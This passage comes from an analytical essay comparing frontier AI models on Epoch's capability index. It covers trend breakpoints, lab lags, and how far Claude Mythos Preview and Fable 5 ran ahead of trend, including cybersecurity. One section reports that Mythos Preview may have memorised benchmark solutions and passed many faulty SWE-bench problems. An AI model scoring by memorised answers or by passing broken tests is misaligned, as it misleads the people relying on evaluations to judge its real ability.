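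The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. A single straight line fitted the scores best. Epoch suggested that recent training hadn't focused on such restricted conditions. However, Epoch had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

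### How much of the acceleration depends on GPT-4

All four preparations keep GPT-4, which has an unusually strong effect on the size of the acceleration. Epoch's non-reasoning line rises 6.4 points a year with GPT-4 included, but 10.8 when refitted to the nine models from Claude 3 Opus onwards. The reasoning line rises 14.2 points a year, which is 2.2 times as fast as the first figure but only 1.3 times as fast as the second.

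This also changes what kind of break reasoning models appear to have made. The table extends both versions of the non-reasoning line and shows how far later record-setting models were above each:

| Model | Release | Points above line with GPT-4 | Points above line without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 10.7 | 8.3 |
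| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11.6 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 12.9 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 18.8 | 12.0 |

The gap widens at every step when the fit includes GPT-4, as it would if progress had accelerated. When the fit excludes GPT-4, the gap stays near eight points for almost a year, which looks like a one-off jump, and widens again only in 2026. The interpretation of the whole trend therefore depends on whether GPT-4 was an outlier or a fair measure of the field in early 2023.

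GPT-3.5 gives some reason to keep the slower early slope, but its score is uncertain. From GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus, the frontier gained about eight points in nearly two years, or four points a year. However, GPT-3.5 was scored on few of the tests, and its interval runs from 104 to 122. Even if the score for Claude 3 Opus were exact, the early pace could have been anything from 2 to 11 points a year.

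Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis had the same shortage of early data. It put the breakpoint at 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models and less than six weeks after the end of GPT-4's lead. Only six of its 17 record-setting models came before that date. The estimated slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, but the 90% interval for the ratio of the slopes was 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the breakpoint ran from March 2023 to August 2024. Ho and colleagues also found a breakpoint in April 2024, with a ratio of 1.95, just below the 2 they required for a detection. The evidence for some speed-up is good, but the releases were too sparse to show exactly when it began or how large it was.

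### Measuring a gap between labs

Sparse releases also make it hard to measure how far one lab is behind another. If two labs never release models with exactly the same score, we can't simply count the days between matching releases. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) described three solutions and applied them to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026.

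A preliminary score of 155.5 put Kimi K3 between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex from 5 February and GPT-5.4 Pro from 5 March. The three methods gave different gaps:

- next model above, GPT-5.4 Pro: 4.4 months
- next model below, GPT-5.3 Codex: 5.3 months
- lines fitted to the leading Chinese and American models: 6.1 months

Measuring the gap from the next American frontier model above Kimi K3 tends to make it too short, because the American frontier had probably passed Kimi K3's level before that model came out. Measuring from the next model below makes the gap too long, because the frontier had not yet reached Kimi K3's level when that model came out. The two estimates give a range as wide as the time between the two frontier releases.

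That range was narrow in 2026, when OpenAI was releasing often, but it would have been very wide around GPT-4's year. A model that scored 126.3 at the end of June 2024 would have been between 4 months (counting from Claude 3 Opus) and 15.6 months (counting from GPT-4) behind.

The fitted lines avoid that problem and show whether the gap is growing. scaling01 preferred them for these reasons, but warned that the result depends on the type of curve and that a smooth line can hide a sudden change. The 6.1-month estimate is outside the range from the neighbouring models because it describes the usual gap between Chinese and American models rather than Kimi K3's own gap. Kimi K3 was probably a little better than the Chinese trend predicted.

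Kimi K3 scored noticeably higher in Epoch's September table, at 157.3, but its score was still between those of the same two OpenAI models, so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months didn't change. The gap measured against Epoch's cross-lab line was 5.1 months.

All of these are backward-looking gaps, which measure how long ago the leaders were as good as the follower is now. A forward-looking gap measures how long the follower will take to match the leader's current best. scaling01's fitted lines imply that Chinese models would need 11 months from April 2026 to match Claude Mythos Preview, nearly twice the backward-looking gap. The two gaps are equal only if both sides keep improving at the same steady pace. GPT-4's 352 days in the lead are also a forward-looking gap, but one that was observed rather than forecast.

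### Using later releases to identify the cause

Later releases can show what caused an apparent leap. If it was a one-off jump, their scores will stay above the old trend line by a constant amount. If progress accelerated, the gap will keep growing. If the step was large only because of a long wait or a lucky score, later scores will be on the old line.

To test for a return to trend, the analyst has to include strong models that don't set records. If a release is six months ahead of trend, a model exactly on the old trend line can't beat it for six months, so a list of records would leave out the models that show a return to trend. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 was back near Anthropic's old line nine days after Mythos Preview, but it set no record. Epoch's named releases are better suited to this test than its record-setting ones.

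The more widely models scatter around the trend, the more releases must follow a jump before we can tell whether it lasted or progress returned to the old trend. Epoch's 13 reasoning models typically scatter by about 1.2 points. A five-point jump is about four times that, so one or two later releases are enough. A two-point jump takes about three releases.

Telling a jump from an acceleration takes longer, because the analyst has to measure a new slope. With n releases spaced g years apart and a scatter of σ points, the slope's standard error is:

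standard error = σ / (g × √(n(n² − 1)/12))

To have an 80% chance of detecting a change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the change in slope must be about 2.8 times this error. With a scatter of 1.2 points, an old pace of 14 points a year and a release every two months, that gives:

| Releases, including the first | Months covered | Smallest detectable slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2.0 |
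| 4 | 6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 12 | 1.3 |

It therefore takes about three releases to detect a doubling of the pace and seven to detect a 30% increase. The time covered matters more than the number of models. Detecting a doubling would take five models over four months if releases were monthly, and two models over six months if they came every six months.

These are best cases because they assume that the old line is known exactly, that the analyst knows when the change began, and that the models' errors are independent. Ho and colleagues simulated the harder problem, in which a computer must also find the breakpoint. With moderate noise, their method detected a doubled pace within two to three months, but it also gave false alarms in 38% of simulations on average. Detection took about four times as long when they raised the noise from half the normal level to four times that level.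 The researchers recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

The two models that reached 174 in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, came out too close together to reveal a slope. Epoch's September line was at 167.9 when Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. For a leading model released six months later, on 9 May 2027, the three possibilities predict:

- return to the old line: 175
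- a one-off jump, then the old pace: 181
- a doubled pace from November onwards: 188

The first figure could be as high as 178, because November's edition of the index may score leading models one to three points higher than September's. Even so, the predictions should be far enough apart by May for a few strong releases to distinguish them. If the old trend returns, no model on it would beat 174 until between late January and mid-April 2027. A long stretch without a new record would then suggest that the frontier was back on its old trend, and wouldn't mean that progress had stalled.

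## Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5 measured against both lines

Claude Fable 5 gives the cleanest test of how much the choice of trend line matters, because its date and score are the same for both lines and only the models used to draw each line differ. Anthropic announced it and put it on sale on the same day, 9 June 2026. Epoch AI's September table scores Fable 5, its rivals and Anthropic's earlier models on a single edition of the index.

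On 9 June the cross-lab frontier line stood at 161.95, and Fable 5 scored 162.48:

(162.48 − 161.95) / 14.2 × 12 = 0.4 months ahead

That is about two weeks. For the own-lineage line, the table below lists the eight models that were Anthropic's best when they came out, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude that Epoch counts as a reasoning model. The last column shows how far each model was behind the cross-lab line on its release date.

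| Model | Release | ECI | Months behind cross-lab line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.0 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 144.4 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 146.9 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 155.9 | 3.3 |
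| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | 3.2 |

A least-squares line through these eight scores rises 14.0 points a year and reaches 157.97 on 9 June:

(162.48 − 157.97) / 14.0 × 12 = 3.9 months ahead

Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5's score runs from 159.33 to 165.76. With both lines held fixed, that range puts Fable 5 between 2.2 months behind and 3.2 months ahead of the cross-lab line, so error in the score could change whether it counts as ahead or behind. Fable 5 stays ahead of Anthropic's own line across the whole interval, by 1.2 to 6.7 months.

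A simple 90% prediction range shows whether either lead is larger than the usual scatter of models around the line. With Fable 5 left out of both fits, the range is 159.3 to 164.3 for the next record-setting model from any lab, and 154.8 to 161.2 for the next model to become Anthropic's best. Fable 5 is near the middle of the first range and 1.3 points above the top of the second, so by this test it was unusual for Anthropic but not for the industry. Epoch's fuller method also allows for errors in the index itself, which would widen both ranges and might bring Fable 5 inside the second.

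Leaving Fable 5 out of both fits is also fairer, because Epoch's published line includes it and the Anthropic line doesn't. Without Fable 5, the cross-lab line predicts a score of 161.8, and the model's lead grows from 0.4 months to 0.6. Starting the Anthropic line at Claude 3 Opus adds three models but changes the predicted score by only about 0.01 points.

### Why the leads differ by a lab's usual lag

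The gap between the two verdicts is close to Anthropic's usual distance behind the frontier, and there is a simple reason for that. Suppose that the frontier line has the value F on the release date and rises b points a year. Suppose also that a lab's own line has the same slope but runs g months behind, so that it is always b × g/12 points lower. A model with score S is then this far ahead of the lab's own line:

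own-line lead = 12 × (S − F + b × g/12) / b = 12 × (S − F) / b + g

The first term on the right is the lead over the cross-lab line, which gives:

own-line lead = cross-lab lead + usual lag

For Fable 5 the lag comes from the distance between the two lines on 9 June:

(161.95 − 157.97) / 14.2 × 12 = 3.4 months

Adding the cross-lab lead of 0.4 months gives 3.8 months. The directly calculated figure was 3.9 months, and the two differ because the slopes are 14.2 and 14.0.

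A lab that is usually behind can therefore release a model that is ahead of its own trend but behind the cross-lab trend. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 161.59 on 24 July, which put it 1.6 months ahead of Anthropic's line and 1.8 months behind the cross-lab line. A lab that normally sets the records has little lag, so the two lines are nearly the same.

If the slopes differ, the lag is changing, and the sum needs an adjustment. With O for the value of the lab's own line on the release date:

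own-line lead = (frontier slope / own slope) × cross-lab lead + 12 × (F − O) / own slope

If a lab gains 20 points a year and its line is four points below the frontier line, a model exactly on the frontier line would be 2.4 months ahead of the lab's own line. At the frontier's slower pace, those four points would represent 3.4 months of progress.

About 3.3 of Fable 5's 3.9 months therefore came from closing Anthropic's usual gap, and 0.6 from moving past the frontier trend. This split doesn't explain how Anthropic closed the gap. The usual gap is also an average, and the lag ranged from 1.6 to 4.7 months. Opus 4.6 was less than two months behind the frontier line in February, so Fable 5 was a smaller jump from Anthropic's best recent result than from its average.

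METR tested the same model before release, in its Mythos 5 configuration, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. According to Anthropic, METR found the results consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement". That agrees with the cross-lab verdict, although METR added that the tasks were too few and too easy to put an upper limit on what the model could do.

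### Rebuilding a score for Mythos Preview

The same comparison is harder for Claude Mythos Preview because Epoch's September table has no score for it. Anthropic's index, the AECI, includes the model, but its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's scores for other companies' models. *How good is Mythos?* put Mythos Preview five to seven months ahead of the earlier Claude models on Anthropic's chart, then estimated where it would stand among models from every lab.

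The essay used three methods to make the estimate. The first ran Anthropic's published benchmark results for Mythos Preview through Epoch's public code, keeping only the benchmarks that Epoch also uses. The second replaced one benchmark that the essay described as faulty and added several that Epoch leaves out. The third converted the AECI score directly, using a line fitted to the models with scores on both indexes.

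The last column of the table is a new calculation that compares each estimated score with Anthropic's own line on 7 April 2026, when the company announced Mythos Preview. That line uses Epoch's September scores for the six models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6. It stood at 155.3 that day and rose 13.7 points a year.

| Method | Estimated ECI | Months ahead of all labs | Range | Months ahead of Anthropic's own line |
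|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's benchmarks only | 160.35 | 1.0 | −1 to 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Converted from the AECI | 161 | 1.6 | −1 to 4 | 5.0 |
| Revised set of benchmarks | 161.5 | 2.0 | 0.3 to 4.5 | 5.4 |

The last column uses scores from two editions of the index. This should make little difference, because Opus 4.6 scored 155.2 when the essay appeared in May and 155.0 in September.

Anthropic's usual lag accounts for nearly all of the disagreement. The two verdicts differ by 3.4 months in every row. The cross-lab line, fitted only to models that came out before Mythos Preview, stood at 158.8 on 7 April, 3.5 points above Anthropic's line, which is equivalent to a lag of 3.1 months. The other 0.3 months probably come from the essay's use of an earlier edition of the index for its frontier line.

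The last column also matches Anthropic's later calculation, which put Mythos Preview 5.1 months above its own trend. Only the top of the essay's five-to-seven-month range still needs explaining. The choice of tests may contribute, since most of the AECI's benchmarks are internal to Anthropic.

An error in Anthropic's first chart doesn't explain it. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* (2026), a statistical consultant's analysis, points out that Anthropic set the scale by giving 130 points to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original June version. Anthropic corrected this later in April. The mistake shifted and stretched the scale, which changed the number of points between models but not the number of months.

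The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad clearly shows the effect of the baseline. Mythos Preview scored 97.6%, which *How good is Mythos?* calls a very large improvement on Anthropic's previous models, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had already scored about 95% in March. The result would therefore appear as a leap in an average over Anthropic's models but barely change an average over all companies' models.

### How much depends on one programming test

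The two-month estimate is the most favourable of the three, and it is sensitive to SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems from real software projects. Mythos Preview was about three months ahead of trend on that benchmark, its best result on any test judged sound in the essay. Without SWE-bench Pro, the estimated ECI falls by 0.9 points and the lead over all labs falls from 2.0 months to about 1.2.

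There are reasons to be careful with the higher figure. The revised set of benchmarks applies only to Mythos Preview, and the other models keep their Epoch scores from the original set. If a rival was also unusually good at SWE-bench Pro, its score doesn't reflect that. Mythos Preview may also have memorised some of its solutions. Anthropic had an AI model judge how likely this was for each solution. The median estimate was 42% for SWE-bench Pro and 35% for an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, even though SWE-bench Pro's designers chose its problems to make memorisation less likely. Either the training data contained many of the answers or the judge's estimates are unreliable.

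OpenAI had examined 138 of the 500 problems in the older benchmark, which the essay replaced, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests rejected correct programs, for example because they required a function name that wasn't in the question. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it failed only about 30 problems and must have passed at least 50 of the faulty ones.

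On that test alone, Mythos Preview was ten months ahead of the trend across all labs. A cross-lab baseline doesn't protect against a faulty benchmark. Other models had been stuck below the test's ceiling for nearly a year, and the flat trend made the jump look enormous.

On most of the other tests in the essay, Mythos Preview was close to its rivals. It was 1.2 months ahead of trend on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. It scored 82% on a set of command-line tasks, where GPT-5.5 scored 82.7%, and was a few points behind GPT-5.5 Pro at finding obscure information on the web. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. All three estimates of Mythos Preview's ECI fall between those two models' scores of 158.67 and 161.71.

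The rebuilt scores also shrink Fable 5's lead over Anthropic's own trend. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's best model from April to June, so the company's trend line should arguably include it. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 would then drop out, because neither beat it. With Mythos Preview at 160.35, the line rises 16.6 points a year and reaches 160.4 on 9 June, which cuts Fable 5's lead from 3.9 months to 1.5. With Mythos Preview at 161.5, the lead is 1.0 months. Most of Fable 5's apparent jump over Anthropic's own trend had therefore already happened two months earlier with Mythos Preview, which the public couldn't use.

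### The claim of eight months' progress in two

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026), an article on AI forecasting, took the own-lineage comparison much further. Its title comes from the highest of Anthropic's slope ratios, the one with a breakpoint at Opus 4.6. Two months passed between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and the article multiplied them by the ratio:

2 × 4.28 = 8.6 months of progress

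The article's reading of the chart gave a lower figure. Opus 4.6 appeared to score about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161, and a gain of eight points takes 6.1 months at the earlier pace of 15.7 points a year. The author noticed the discrepancy and suspected an error in reading the chart. The way the ratio works is a more likely cause, because a slope of 67.4 points a year produces 11.3 points in 61 days, about three more than the models gained. If the fitted line passed below Opus 4.6, the steep segment started below that model's actual score, and part of what Opus 4.6 had already achieved counted as later progress.

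Even the six months are not a lead of six months over trend. Two of them would have been normal progress for the time that passed, and Opus 4.6 was itself above Anthropic's line. These quantities are related as follows:

new lead = old lead + months of progress gained − months elapsed

On Epoch's scale, with Mythos Preview at 161, this gives:

1.7 + 5.3 − 2.0 = 5.0 months ahead

So "five months of progress in two" and "five months ahead of Anthropic's trend" both fairly describe the same scores. The number happens to be the same because Opus 4.6's earlier lead almost cancels the time that passed.

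The frontier as a whole moved much less. The previous record was 158.55, set by GPT-5.4 Pro 33 days before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview beat it by 1.8 to 3.0 points, depending on the estimate, which equals 1.5 to 2.5 months of progress in just over one month. Anyone with access to the best model from any company would have seen faster progress than usual that month, but not a half-year leap.

The article also projected what would happen if Anthropic's new pace continued. It put the doubling time for time horizons at three months, then applied a threefold speed-up, roughly the middle of Anthropic's range. Doubling once a month from an estimated 87 hours would have produced a horizon of more than 11,000 hours by the end of 2026, or over five years of full-time work. The author didn't think this likely and expected the jump to be an outlier. That caution is supported by METR's November update,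 in which the longest horizon for a public model was 27 hours. The tasks had changed by then and labs had stronger unreleased models, but neither could plausibly explain a 400-fold difference.

### What METR could measure

On 8 May, METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, which is too imprecise to settle how large the jump was. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned the same day that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

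The interval covers 2.7 doublings, or almost ten months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. It also includes METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, so on this evidence Mythos Preview could have been a major advance or no advance.

Anthropic's index constrains the time horizon only loosely, as two forecasts made from it show. The article on eight months of progress converted the highest slope ratio into doublings and arrived at 87 hours. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* fitted a line to the models that had both an AECI score and a METR measurement, and predicted 40 hours for Mythos Preview and 19 for Opus 4.7. METR's interval includes 40 hours but excludes 87, which favours the more conventional method of fitting a line.

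The consultant's analysis also predicted 80% horizons, which were short enough for METR to measure. It predicted 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview, and METR measured 3.1 hours. The 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was 1.2 hours, so Mythos Preview gained 1.4 doublings, or about five months of progress at the recent pace. This again looks like a large jump within Anthropic's own series.

The measured value is still well below the prediction. The prediction may have been too high, but the two results also come from different versions of Mythos Preview. METR tested an early version, and Anthropic's index gave the score of the best version. If the relationship between the two measures holds, the early version would have scored about three AECI points lower, equal to nearly three months of progress at Anthropic's old pace. Mixing results from the two versions could therefore introduce an error larger than Mythos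 Preview's whole lead over the cross-lab trend.

### A jump that the cross-lab line did not shrink

The two versions mattered most in cybersecurity, the field in which Anthropic had claimed a leap. *How good is Mythos?* compared Mythos Preview with the best earlier models from all labs on each available test, then took the median lead. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests into a cyber version of the ECI and reached a very different answer:

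| Analysis | Mythos Preview, months ahead | GPT-5.5, months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| *How good is Mythos?*, May | 0.75 (90th percentile 2.6) | 1.4 (90th percentile 4.8) |
| Epoch AI, June | 7 (90% interval 3 to 13) | 3 (90% interval 1 to 5) |

Both analyses used a cross-lab baseline, so the choice of baseline doesn't explain why their results differ. In May, Mythos Preview looked ordinary and slightly less far ahead of trend than GPT-5.5. A month later, it appeared more than twice as far ahead as GPT-5.5, and the interval excluded an on-trend result.

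Part of the change came from testing the later version of Mythos Preview. Epoch distinguishes an early internal version from the much stronger April version, which Anthropic gave to its partners. Several of the first outside evaluations used the early version, which was indeed close to GPT-5.5.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both the early version and the newer one. Its two hardest tests are simulated networks in which a model has to complete a long series of steps. AISI reported that the early version finished the first test in three of ten attempts but couldn't finish the second. GPT-5.5 finished the first in two of ten. According to AISI, the newer version finished the first in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. No model had completed the second test before.

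With ten attempts each, two equally capable models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the improvement from three to six is weak evidence by itself. The improvement on the second test makes luck a less likely explanation. Epoch couldn't include the second result in its index because AISI hadn't published the average number of steps completed.

The other part of the change came from better tests. Many early comparisons used benchmarks on which the leading models were already close to the highest possible score. On one of them, CyberGym, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* treated this small gap as its best evidence against a large jump. Epoch disagreed because it suspected that unclear questions kept scores well below 100%. If so, two models of very different ability could both be near the practical maximum. Much of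 the lead that Epoch found came from newer, harder benchmarks, which had room for a strong model to stand out.

GPT-5.5 was the same model in both analyses, so the increase in its lead from 1.4 months to 3 gives a rough idea of how much the tests and the method mattered. They may have affected Mythos Preview's lead more, because a test's ceiling hides more of a stronger model's advantage. The published figures aren't enough to separate that effect from the effect of switching to the April version.

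Dating Mythos Preview from Fable 5's release in June instead of its own announcement in April would shorten the seven-month lead by 2.1 months, but still leave almost five. A lab's lead over its own line equals its lead over the cross-lab line plus its usual lag behind that line, so a comparison with earlier Claude models would show a smaller jump only if Anthropic normally led the field in cybersecurity.

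Epoch's result covers only some cybersecurity skills. Most of the 15 tests measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw, and there was no benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which scores could still rise much. Epoch looked instead at the number of serious flaws that 21 organisations reported, which was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's partner programme offered up to $100 million of free model use, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they were searching much harder. Epoch thought that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and it did not estimate how many months ahead Mythos Preview was in this skill.
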